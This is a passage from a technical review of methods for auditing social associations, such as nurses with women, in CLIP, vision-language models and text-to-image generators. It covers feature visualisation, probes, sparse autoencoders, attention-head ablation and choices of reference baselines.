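Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, found that synthetic images helped people predict what activates a unit, but did not separate causes from their usual surroundings any better than photographs did. Supporters of synthetic images argue that they isolate causes, because dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces in photographs, whereas an optimised image might show only the eye that matters. To test this, the researchers covered one of two places in a photograph with a plain square and asked participants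 which version would activate the unit more. Participants were right 67–68% of the time with synthetic images, 66–67% with photographs or other alternatives, and 60% with no example images. An auditor therefore has reason to doubt that synthetic images will separate "nurse" from "woman" any better than photographs would.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected answers from more than 1,900 people about nine networks. As in Inception-V1, photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network for which they tested both, including a CLIP model. They then made the task slightly harder for the CLIP model and an ordinary ResNet-50 by choosing photographs with less extreme activations. Accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply.

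### Newer methods

Later methods produce clearer pictures, but their evaluations don't fully answer these objections. One such method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves, fixing the strength of each wave at a value typical of photographs and adjusting only the waves' positions. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) reports a study in which 191 people predicted which of two images would activate a unit more strongly. Different groups saw MACO images with or without a mask, images from an older method, or no examples. No group saw photographs as examples, so the study can't show whether MACO images are more informative than photographs.

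*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead adjusts the image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs. In a user study, 58 participants rated these images higher than those from earlier methods and described them more accurately. A CLIP model correctly classified 66.6% of VITAL's images from ResNet-50, compared with 12.9% for MACO and 69.1% for real photographs.

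For an association audit, VITAL's reference photographs raise the same problem as in D'Orazio and colleagues' method. If most of the photographs for "nurse" show women, the generated image probably will too. VITAL can weight activations by their relevance to the unit, to keep out things like the grass behind a bird's beak, but Görgün and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and left CLIP to future work. VITAL would also have an advantage in Geirhos and colleagues' layer-by-layer check, because it optimises something close to what the check measures.

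### What this means for association audits

Many images match the same target, so the details of the optimisation help determine which one appears. For example, Kazemi and colleagues randomly shift the image's hue at each step, by up to a tenth of the colour circle in either direction. In a test of whether CLIP associates lemons with yellow, the image would have to match "lemon" even when its yellow had shifted towards orange or green. This makes the method less sensitive to the exact colour.

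Wybitul and colleagues initially gave extra weight to the centre of the image. This may help to produce a recognisable duck, but it makes the lake around the duck less likely to appear, and an auditor studying birds and backgrounds would be looking for the lake. An auditor can repeat the optimisation with different settings and report how often a detail survives. If a woman appears under only one set of penalties, her appearance is weak evidence about the model.

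The labels can introduce associations too. The second CLIP model, which sorted Kazemi and colleagues' images by gender, may have learned the same link between scrubs and women as the first. Suppose 100 inverted images of nurses show 30 clear women, 20 clear men and 50 figures in scrubs of unclear gender. A labeller that counts all the unclear figures as women would report 80% women. The control with male nurses doesn't rule this out, because adding "male" to the prompt may produce faces that are easy to classify. Human annotators who can answer "unclear" would reveal the problem, although they may also guess from the uniform.

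The safety filter that counted sexual images raises a similar concern. If it compares CLIP embeddings, an image optimised for CLIP could trigger it without showing anything a person would call sexual, so people need to check a sample of the flagged images. GPT-5, which labelled the Gemma images, is more independent, but it too may have learned common stereotypes from its training data.

Labelling is even harder when an image spells out the concept, because GPT-5 can label the image a success based only on the written word "nurse". A CLIP labeller may also respond to the written word "woman" rather than to a person. Images with legible text need their own category in the results.

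Wybitul and colleagues concede that a failed image doesn't show that an association is absent, and that the restrictions they use to get natural-looking images may hide some real correspondences. Kazemi and colleagues got poor images from CLIP models trained on only 12 or 15 million image–text pairs, so a blurred image of a nurse from one of those models wouldn't be evidence that the model has less gender bias. Trying "a female nurse" and "a male nurse" first helps, because if the method can't produce a recognisable person of either gender, its result for "a nurse" is uninformative.

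### The case of "a beautiful landscape"

Kazemi and colleagues' landscape result seems contradictory. The words closest to the prompt were harmless, but the 20 words closest to the synthesised image were mostly insults and slurs, even though the program had adjusted that image to match the prompt.

This is possible because the match is imperfect. Suppose that the image reaches a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the prompt. If its embedding has length 1, it consists of a part of length 0.6 in the prompt's direction and a part of length 0.8 at right angles to it. A word's similarity to the image is then

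0.6 × (similarity to the prompt) + 0.8 × (similarity to the remaining part)

The words closest to a generated image may depend mainly on the part of its embedding that doesn't match the prompt, because the optimisation rewards only the part that does. Suppose the matching part has a weight of 0.6 and the other part has a weight of 0.8. If "scenic" scores 0.8 on the matching part and 0 on the other, its total is 0.48. An insult that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.70, so it ranks closer to the image than "scenic" does, despite its lower score on the matching part.

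The image may expose a hidden association. CLIP's training data may have included sexual photographs with captions about beauty or scenery, and the image encoder may have linked sexual content to those subjects even though the prompt's closest words don't show it. The safety filter flagged three images that each started from different noise, which fits this explanation. But most of the words on the list are terms of abuse, not descriptions of sex or nudity, and the list also contains "zip" and "upper".

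The words may instead be an artefact of optimisation. Inverted images differ from photographs, so their embeddings may lie in unusual places, where the closest words mean little. The vocabulary may also contribute, because it combines 10,000 common English words with about 1,900 from lists of obscenities, offensive terms and body parts. That share, about one word in six, is too small to explain a list made up mostly of insults, but it gives an oddly placed embedding many offensive words to be close to. The filter also flagged images for "The map of the African continent" and for a prompt about a scientist, which could mean either that sexual content is widespread in the training data or that the procedure has a general fault.

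Kazemi and colleagues report a useful control for an actress's name, but not for the landscape. Sexual words were close to the name itself, and several were among the 200 closest to an ordinary photograph of her from the internet, so that association doesn't depend on image synthesis.

The corresponding test for landscapes would use the same word list on photographs of landscapes, photographs of an unrelated subject such as kettles, and synthesised images of both. If landscape photographs are closer to sexual words than kettle photographs are, the hidden association is real. If both kinds of photograph are close to harmless words, but synthesised kettles are close to insults as synthesised landscapes are, optimisation is the likely cause. If even the kettle photographs are close to insults, the problem is in comparing image embeddings with single words.

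## Which parts of a model carry an association, and does the model use them?

A synthesised image can show that a layer's representation of "nurse" matches a picture of a woman, but not which part of the representation carries the association or whether the model uses it when answering. To find out, auditors locate a concept in the activations with a probe or a sparse autoencoder, then change that part of the activations and check whether the output changes.

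### Training a probe

To build a gender probe, an auditor collects photographs of people, labels them by perceived gender, runs them through the model and stores the activations h from one layer. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the picture shows a woman. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for women and low for men. The model itself stays the same. The auditor then measures the probe's accuracy on new photographs.

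High accuracy shows only that the activations contain information that separates the two groups. The network computes its activations from the picture, so they may retain much of what the picture shows, even if that information doesn't affect any answer.

A probe's results also depend on what it learns from its own training photographs. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, each activation has 3,840 entries, and a linear probe with that many weights can fit almost any labels, even random ones, to 3,000 training photographs. Testing on new photographs exposes this memorisation, but not a shortcut that works in both sets. If most of the women in both sets are nurses and most of the men are mechanics, a probe that has learned to recognise scrubs will score well at predicting gender. It will then return "woman" for a faceless figure in scrubs, and the auditor will attribute to the model an association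 that came from the probe's training photographs. Balancing the occupations within each gender prevents this.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Working with language models, they gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict these labels as a control task. This probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

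For pictures, an auditor could randomly assign each of 40 occupations to group A or group B and train a control probe to predict the group. If the gender probe is right 92% of the time and the control probe 88%, the 92% means little, because a probe of this kind can learn nearly any grouping of occupations. If the control probe were right only 55% of the time, the same 92% would be much more informative about the model. Even then, the gender probe could be finding information that the model never uses.

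### Removing and replacing a concept

A removal test addresses that gap. The auditor scales the probe's direction to length 1, calls it v, and subtracts the part of each activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

The original probe can no longer distinguish the groups, and the model continues its computation from h′. If the model now answers "female" for fewer of the faceless nurses, the removed part contributed to those answers. Removing a random direction shows how many answers would change after similar damage. A network can store the same information in several directions, so a new probe trained on h′ tests whether gender information remains. If the new probe still reaches 90%, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model doesn't use gender information. Removal can also erase other information. If the directions for "woman" and "scrubs" overlap, the answer may change because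 the model no longer recognises the scrubs.

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, used a more demanding test, in which they replaced one colour with another. If a and b are the directions for red and blue, each visual token becomes

h′ = h − (h · a) a + (h · a) b

so that whatever the token had of red, it now has of blue. They then asked the model for the colour of the object. They compared three ways of finding the directions: a probe, a probe restricted to the main directions of variation among all the probes, and a centroid, which is the average activation for one colour minus the overall average. With 60 real photographs and five target colours for each, the model named the new colour at these rates:

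| Source of the direction | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Restricted probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

A probe can find a direction that separates two classes but differs from the direction in which the activations shift between them. Suppose each activation has two numbers, (1 + n, n) for yellow objects and (n, n) for all others, where n is noise that varies from picture to picture. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and gives exactly 1 for yellow objects and 0 for the others. Its direction is (1, −1), but the difference between the class averages is (1, 0) because the second number is only noise. If the later layers read only the first number, half of the probe's direction is irrelevant to the model.

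The table somewhat overstates the case against probes. Savietto and colleagues trained the probes on scenes with several coloured shapes but computed the centroids from pictures of a single shape, so the two methods also differed in their training images. Their formula also has no adjustable strength. If activations have only a small component along a probe's direction, the edit is small too, and a larger one might have worked. The 61.1% for InternVL shows that probe directions don't always fail. Still, an auditor who has only a probe's accuracy has no good reason to assume that the model uses the probe's direction.

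The measured effect also depends on which output is tested. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) added the direction of an absent object to the visual tokens of 108 photographs in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The model then mentioned that object in 87% of its captions, but never when they added a random direction or the direction of an unrelated object instead. When they asked whether the object was in the picture, the share of "yes" answers rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%. Random directions had a similar effect on these answers, so an audit with only yes-or-no questions would have missed the influence almost completely.

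Adding a direction shows that later layers respond to it, but not that ordinary photographs produce it. For the nurse example, the auditor would also need to find the "woman" direction in the model's activations for unedited pictures of faceless nurses, and show that removing it changes the answer.

### Splitting an embedding into concepts

A probe can find only the concept that somebody trained it to find. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, instead split a CLIP image embedding z into many named concepts at once. Their method looks for weights w that minimise

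‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with no weight below zero

Each column of C is the text embedding of one of 15,000 words and two-word phrases that are common in LAION-400M captions. The first term rewards a weighted sum of these embeddings that is close to the image's embedding. The second penalizes the sum of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero and typically leaves 5 to 20 concepts. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. They first subtract the average image embedding from each image's embedding and the average concept embedding from each concept's embedding, because CLIP places images and texts in different regions.

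They applied this to CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs with 600 in each class. For the class "woman", "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts. For "man", the only clothing concepts in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They looked through the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partially undressed.

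This is good evidence of a bias in CIFAR-100, which a model trained on those photographs could learn. It doesn't show that CLIP associates women with swimwear, because the pictures did contain swimwear. An audit of CLIP would have to check whether "swimwear" also appears in the decompositions of photographs of fully dressed women.

Researchers can also edit the weights. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for glasses and eyewear to zero. CLIP's accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while its accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. So the edit was fairly precise, and CLIP's gender labels for these portraits depend little on those concepts. However, the decomposition leaves out part of the embedding. The weighted sums preserved much of CLIP's classification accuracy, but by cosine similarity they were often no closer to the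 original embeddings than sums built from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly unrelated to meaning. Some of it could also be concepts that the list has no word for.

A sparse autoencoder learns its own dictionary. It computes

f = ReLU(W_enc (h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec f + b

Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training reduces the difference between h and ĥ while keeping most features at zero, either by adding a penalty on f or by keeping only its k largest entries. The penalty makes active features look weaker than they are, and a fixed k assigns as many features to an image of a plain white wall as to one of a crowded street.

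Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, train a sparse autoencoder with many values of k, the number of features allowed to be active, at once. Each value is double the last, and the reconstruction errors are added together. This makes the few most active features approximate the embedding on their own, while the others refine it. In one version with 6,144 features, about 17% (roughly 1,050) were active for a typical photograph, compared with SpLiCE's 5 to 20 concepts. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the weak activations to reconstruction rather than meaning, and confirmed names for only 140 features.

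They used those names to study a gender classifier they had trained on CLIP embeddings of CelebA portraits. A statistical analysis linked the "bearded" feature to a prediction of "male" and the "blonde" feature to "female". "Glasses" had a modest link to "male". To test these links, they raised one feature at a time in a portrait of a woman, converted the result back into a CLIP embedding and ran the classifier again. Raising "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction towards "male", and raising "blonde" moved it towards "female". Each effect levelled off as the feature grew stronger. They repeated the test on a portrait of a man.

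The beard result is hardly a stereotype, since beards are real evidence of perceived gender. The glasses result seems to conflict with the small effect that Bhalla and colleagues found, but they removed the concept and measured accuracy over many portraits, while this experiment exaggerated it and measured the probability for single portraits. A concept can shift a probability without changing many labels. The classifier also learned from CelebA, so it may have picked up the link with glasses there rather than from CLIP.

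### Suppressing backgrounds in pictures of birds

Waterbirds is a test set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The model classifies each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and the background is often misleading. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird type and background. A small CLIP model had a worst-group accuracy of 22.43%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing, and an overall accuracy of 68.81%.

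Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried to reduce CLIP's reliance on the background when classifying birds. They trained autoencoders on each of the model's 12 layers and selected the features that were more active on pictures with water backgrounds than on the rest, by at least a chosen threshold. They then set those features to zero and classified the birds again. In a strict version, they chose the threshold that did best on both overall and worst-group accuracy in a validation set. In a relaxed version, they prioritized worst-group accuracy and allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%.

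The strict version's best worst-group accuracy was 24.61%, in layer 2. The relaxed version reached 36.6% in layer 5, and overall accuracy rose slightly to 70.07%. Suppressing random features barely changed worst-group accuracy, so the gain came from the chosen features. On CelebA, suppressing features for blond hair similarly raised worst-group accuracy at classifying gender from 77.78% to 81.11% in the strict version and 86.67% in the relaxed version.

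However, these are the best results from many attempts. Joseph and colleagues tried three kinds of autoencoder on each layer for Waterbirds, and in the strict version only 5 of the 36 combinations improved accuracy on the worst group. Two reduced it and 29 didn't change it. Even 36.6% is well below chance. This may be partly because the selection rule picks features for water but not for forests. Some errors may also be unrelated to backgrounds, for example if CLIP doesn't connect a particular species with the word "waterbird". The experiment shows that CLIP uses the suppressed features, but not how much of the remaining error comes from the background.

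### Wrong names for features

The features of a sparse autoencoder have numbers but no names. A researcher who names a feature from the photographs that activate it most can confuse what the feature responds to with the things that usually surround it, as happened with Ferrando and colleagues' feature for branches with berries. Wybitul and colleagues give this risk as one reason to synthesise images instead of searching a collection.

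In an association audit, a mislabeled feature can look like evidence of an association. Suppose a feature responds to scrubs, but the photographs that activate it most all show women in scrubs, so the auditor labels it "woman". The feature will also be active for nurses in scrubs whose faces are hidden, which would seem to show that the model associates nurses with women. Suppressing the feature might even make the answer "female" less likely, because the model no longer detects a nurse. The auditor can check whether the feature responds to scrubs or to women by using photographs of men in scrubs and women in other clothes. Photographs that activate the feature only moderately also help, since the top ones are extreme cases.

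Automatic naming has a different weakness, which is that the word list may not contain a name that fits the feature. Zaigrajew and colleagues compare each feature's direction with the CLIP embeddings of a list of words. This search always returns a closest word, even if none fits, so they follow it with a validation step. Joseph and colleagues raised features to a high value and recorded which of 5,000 words CLIP then favoured. Raising one feature made CLIP favour "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", but also "ring", "mouse" and "shell". They think this feature represents a coherent concept that is missing from their list. Raising many of the features didn't make CLIP favour any particular word. Of the 12,000 they tested in the last layer, 1,322 had a clearly concentrated effect on CLIP's output.

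### Gender and age in CLIP's attention heads

An auditor can examine the parts the network already has instead of learning new features. In each layer of CLIP's image encoder, several attention heads gather information from different patches of the image. The final image embedding is a sum of vectors contributed by all the heads and the network's other components, so the auditor can compare each head's vector with text embeddings.

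In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (March 2026), Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues used this to search for gender and age bias in a CLIP model with 24 layers of 16 heads. They tested it on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's contributions over all photographs of that occupation. They compared this average with text embeddings for the occupation and for groups such as "female" and "older", each averaged over five phrases. They flagged a head if it leaned clearly towards one group and also had some connection with the occupation. They then replaced the flagged heads' contributions with their averages over all photographs, which removes whatever those heads respond to in a particular picture.

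Their measure of bias is Cramér's V. For two genders, V is √(χ²/N), where χ² measures how far the predictions for men and women differ from what we would expect if gender made no difference, and N is the number of photographs. V is 0 if CLIP's predictions are distributed identically for both genders, and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap at all.

Replacing four heads in the last three layers lowered the overall V for gender from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose from 64.30% to 64.72%. With four random heads from the same layers, V stayed at 0.381 on average over ten runs. The effect was much larger for doctors:

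| Heads replaced | Male doctors labelled "doctor" | Male doctors labelled "nurse" | Female doctors labelled "doctor" | Female doctors labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 39.4% | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| One head in the last layer | 38.3% | 37.8% | 26.3% | 60.9% |
| All four | 38.3% | 36.7% | 29.6% | 55.3% |

One head accounted for most of the change, and for about 90% of the reduction among craftspeople, where CLIP often labelled women as sellers. But after all four replacements, about half of the original gap remained in how often CLIP labelled male and female doctors "nurse". Accuracy for real nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points, so part of CLIP's success with nurses depended on the same heads. Yasser and colleagues present the replacement as a way to diagnose bias, not to remove it.

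The results for doctors are easier to interpret than the overall figure of 0.381. The paper says it averages V over the occupations with a significant gender difference, but the five highest values it lists imply an average of at most 0.28, so 0.381 can't be that average. If it pools all the occupations, it also reflects how many of the photographed nurses are women.

The result may also be circular, because Yasser and colleagues chose their thresholds using the same photographs on which they report it. They tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds for choosing suspects and kept the pair that gave the lowest V without reducing accuracy. They answer that random heads had no comparable effect. That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody searched for the best random set. But the drop of 0.019 is more than nine times the standard deviation among the random sets, so the search alone is unlikely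 to explain it.

It is less certain that the main head carries gender itself. Replacing a head removes everything it contributes, so replacing a head that carries clothing could have a similar effect if more of the female doctors than the male doctors wore scrubs. Yasser and colleagues also ran TextSpan, an existing method for finding the texts that best account for how a head's output varies across pictures. For this head, the texts included "A photo of a woman", which supports their reading.

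For age, the same procedure found three suspect heads, but replacing them lowered V only from 0.224 to 0.222. The largest age difference was among guards. CLIP recognised 89.3% of the young guards and 44.8% of the older ones. Replacing the heads left the figure for older guards unchanged and slightly raised V for guards.

The paper says at one point that this confirms age is spread across many parts of the network, but its discussion leaves the question open. Phrases such as "Grown-up" and "Mature adult" may not match how CLIP represents age in pictures, in which case the method would pick the wrong heads. There was also less age bias to find, with significant differences in 7 occupations compared with 19 for gender. Only 29 of the guards were older, so 44.8% means 13 people. One of the three heads suspected of encoding age was also the main gender head, and replacing it increased the age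 difference among guards. A probe trained on photographs of younger and older people could test whether the phrases are the problem, because it wouldn't depend on text.

### How early do text and images align?

Yasser and colleagues could compare heads with phrases because CLIP's training gives matching images and texts similar embeddings at the output. Chat models have no such training objective for their intermediate layers. An auditor who derives a "woman" direction from text and looks for it in the visual tokens of a nurse's image assumes that text and image representations correspond at that layer. If they don't, the audit will find no association even if there is one.

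Wybitul and colleagues' synthesised images suggest that image and text representations correspond from layer 1 of the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, at least for some concepts. Earlier teams had found a correspondence only in later layers. One of those teams trained sparse autoencoders on text and measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of images.

In November 2026, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared text and image directions for 150 concepts in the larger Gemma 3, which has 62 layers. They computed each concept's image direction from the visual tokens of a generated picture, then found the closest of the 150 text directions. This was the same concept's direction for 4% of the concepts at layer 13, 33% at layer 37 and 67% at layer 53, compared with 0.7% by chance. They describe the early-layer figures as consistent with Wybitul and colleagues' results because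 the figures are above chance, but 4% is only six concepts, too few for an auditor to rely on.

They also added text directions to the visual tokens of a plain grey picture. The model never reported the concept at any layer or strength they tried. Directions from pictures worked well in the same position. At layer 5, for example, adding one made the model report the absent object 62% of the time.

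The two studies use models of different sizes, but they also take activations at different positions. Wybitul and colleagues take a word's activation at the word itself. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues prompt the model with "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and take the activation at the end of the prompt. Wybitul and colleagues point out that in early layers the model hasn't yet moved much information from the word to later positions. The text directions at layer 13 may therefore contain little about the concept, which could explain much of the 4% and some of the failures on the grey picture. Repeating the comparison with activations taken at the word would test this explanation.

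The tests also set different standards. Optimisation searches through all possible pictures for one that matches the word, and succeeds if GPT-5 recognises the picture. The other test takes an ordinary picture, which must match its own word better than 149 others. Both results could hold in the same layer if some pictures of a dog match "dog" very well but typical ones match another word better.

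A third method gives a different location for the meeting point. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) passes the activation of one visual token through the model's remaining layers, blocks its access to all other tokens, and checks whether the right word is among the ten most probable. In an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the word first appeared after 31% of the model's depth on average, compared with 56% for an older method called Patchscopes. The average counts a concept that never appears as 100%, so some of the difference comes from finding more concepts rather than finding them earlier. Success at an early layer shows that the information is there in a form the model can use, but because the later layers can translate the activation into words, the activation could still point in a different direction from the word's own.

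| Study | Model | Comparison | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wybitul and colleagues | Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Image optimised to match a word's activation | Roughly half of the animals recognisable at layer 1 of 34 |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | Closest text direction to an image direction | 4% correct at layer 13 of 62 |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | Words read from one visual token through the remaining layers | Right word first appears at 31% of depth on average |

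Directions computed from pictures are safer than directions computed from text for auditing visual tokens in early and middle layers. An auditor who has only a text direction can first test it on photographs where the concept is visibly present or absent. If a "woman" direction doesn't score photographs of women higher than photographs of men at a given layer, its score for a nurse whose face isn't visible is uninformative at that layer.

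## What can be learned from the images a model draws on request?

Anyone with access to an image generator can audit it by requesting pictures and counting what appears in them. Unlike images optimised from internal representations, these are the pictures users see. The auditor writes prompts that don't specify an attribute such as gender, for example "a photo of a nurse", and generates many images for each. Another model usually labels the images, and the auditor compares the share with each label to a reference, such as equal numbers of men and women.

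*Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) distinguishes two tests. In one, the prompt leaves gender out and the auditor records the gender of the people drawn. In the other, the prompt states a gender and the auditor looks for differences in clothes, objects or backgrounds. Most audits concern occupations. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers, of which 32 studied gender, and 23 of those 32 studied occupations.

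### Neutral prompts

A well-known early audit, *Stable Bias* by Luccioni and colleagues (2023), covered about 150 occupations and found mostly men and mostly white people. Newer generators don't all lean the same way. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four prompts that mention no job at all, and generated 400 images per prompt with each model. These are the shares that DeepFace, an automatic face classifier, labelled as men:

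| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

DeepFace labelled both sets, so a bias towards one gender in the classifier can't explain the opposite results. With 400 images per prompt, the difference between "a human being" and "someone" is also too large to be due to chance. An auditor who had tried only one of these prompts would have reported either that GPT Image 1.5 draws almost only men or that it draws mostly women.

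Small samples make the effect of wording harder to measure. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with five wordings per occupation and 20 images per wording. The standard deviation of the male share across wordings averaged 9.6 percentage points in the oldest version and 13.3 in the newest. They conclude that newer versions are more sensitive to wording. But with 20 images per wording, a generator that ignored the wording and drew men and women with equal probability would show a standard deviation of about 11 points. This random variation is smaller for jobs where nearly every picture shows a man, so part of the increase may come from newer versions drawing a more even mix of men and women.

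The audited system may also use a language model to expand short prompts before drawing anything. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that one such model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, often added words like "his", "woman" or "late 40s" to neutral prompts. In that case the association may come from the language model rather than the image network.

### The choice of reference

Auditors often treat equal shares as the standard when a generator draws people, though nobody expects equal numbers of yellow and purple lemons. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, call this standard demographic parity. They distinguish it from proportional representation, where the standard is a real-world figure such as the share of women in a job. A third option is to compare the images with the shares in the training data.

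The choice can completely change the conclusion. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) gives the example of a Stable Diffusion model whose pictures of engineers show women 10% of the time. The table also includes the US labour figure that Gupta and Brown use.

| Reference | Women among engineers | Verdict on a model that draws 10% |
|---|---|---|
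| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points too few |
| Training images with "engineer" in the caption | 25% | 15 points too few |
| US labour statistics, 2023 | 16% | 6 points too few |
| Training images with "engineer" but no gender word in the caption | 10% | No difference |

Comparing the pictures with an equal gender split shows whether they favour one gender. Comparing them with labour statistics shows whether they misrepresent a workforce, and comparing them with the training data shows whether the model exaggerates the imbalance in that data. The training-data comparison is fairer when limited to examples whose captions contain no gender words, because the prompt has none either.

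The reference also affects whether a series of models seems to improve. Gupta and Brown's stereotype score is the distance between the male share and 50%, averaged over occupations. It was 28.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 29.1 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which suggests no progress. But compared with labour statistics, version 1.5 drew 27.1 percentage points fewer women on average, and version 3 Medium 20.4 points fewer. Both results can be right, because a generator that goes from 60% to 90% women among nurses gets closer to the actual workforce but further from equality.

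Labour statistics are also hard to use as a baseline, because one job title can cover occupations with very different shares of women. "Cleaner" could mean janitors, about 29% of whom are women in the United States, or maids and housekeeping cleaners, about 89% of whom are women. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. The four models drew 8–20% women for this prompt, which is 9–21 points below the figure for janitors and 69–81 points below the figure for maids and housekeeping cleaners. "Scientist" is similarly ambiguous, since women are about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists.

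A generator can rank jobs in roughly the right order by their share of women while drawing too few women in nearly all of them, so a high correlation with labour statistics doesn't mean that the shares are right. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, compared the proportion of women in generated pictures with US figures and found correlations of 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion, but nurse was the only occupation whose proportion matched.

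Auditors can also take the reference from other pictures. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) used 48 Google Images results for "computer programmer" in place of equal shares, and its scores changed considerably. A sample of 48 has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so some of that change could be due to chance. Smith and colleagues criticise most audits for reporting only the distance from whatever reference they use, without specifying a failure threshold.

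### How accurate are the automatic labels?

*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checked the labelling step against human judgement. The study used 100 prompts of the form "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". Forty named a profession, 30 a personality trait, 10 an activity, 10 an object and 10 a place. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 each drew 20 images per prompt, for a total of 6,000.

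Two annotators labelled every image independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements, and any image they still disagreed on counted as unclear. Men appeared in 63.50% of the images and women in 24.02%, while 12.48% were unclear because they showed several people, nobody, or no visible face. The unclear share ranged from 7.20% for SD3 to 18.30% for SDXL.

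For each prompt p in the set P, let n_m be the number of images of men and n_f the number of images of women. The model bias score is

score = (1/|P|) Σ_{p ∈ P} |n_m − n_f| / (n_m + n_f)

The score is 0 if every prompt produces equal numbers of men and women, and 1 if every prompt produces only one gender. Suppose a prompt produces 12 men, 5 women and 3 unclear images. Leaving out the unclear images, its contribution is (12 − 5)/(12 + 5) = 7/17, or about 0.41. If an automatic detector labels the three unclear images as men, the contribution rises to 10/20, or 0.50. If it labels them as women, the contribution falls to 4/20, or 0.20.

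SDXL scored 0.752, SD3 0.730 and Dreamlike 0.631 based on the human labels. These scores are less extreme than they look, because the measure takes absolute values and so counts random imbalances as bias. With 20 images per prompt, a generator that chose each person's gender by coin toss would score about 0.18. The score also doesn't show which gender a model favours. SDXL and SD3 drew almost only men as lawyers, while 90% of Dreamlike's lawyers were women. Two in five prompts produced mostly men in one model and mostly women in another. But all three models drew only women as housekeepers and only men with cigars, suits or ties.

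Lyu and colleagues then ran seven existing detectors on the same images. The first three columns of the table give the error in the model bias score as a percentage of the true score. The last row shows their own detector.

| Detector | SDXL | SD3 | Dreamlike | Clear images kept | Unclear images removed | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −8.78% | −3.97% | −4.91% | 100% | 0% | 97.5% | 90.2% |
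| CLIP-Prob | +9.04% | +8.77% | +26.95% | 19.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | +8.11% | +4.66% | +13.80% | 66.2% | 45.1% | 96.5% | 37.4% |
| BLIP-2 | +5.85% | +3.42% | +4.91% | 63.7% | 38.3% | 98.8% | 88.3% |
| Face++ | +2.13% | No result | −5.87% | 97.9% | 71.2% | 98.1% | 77.1% |
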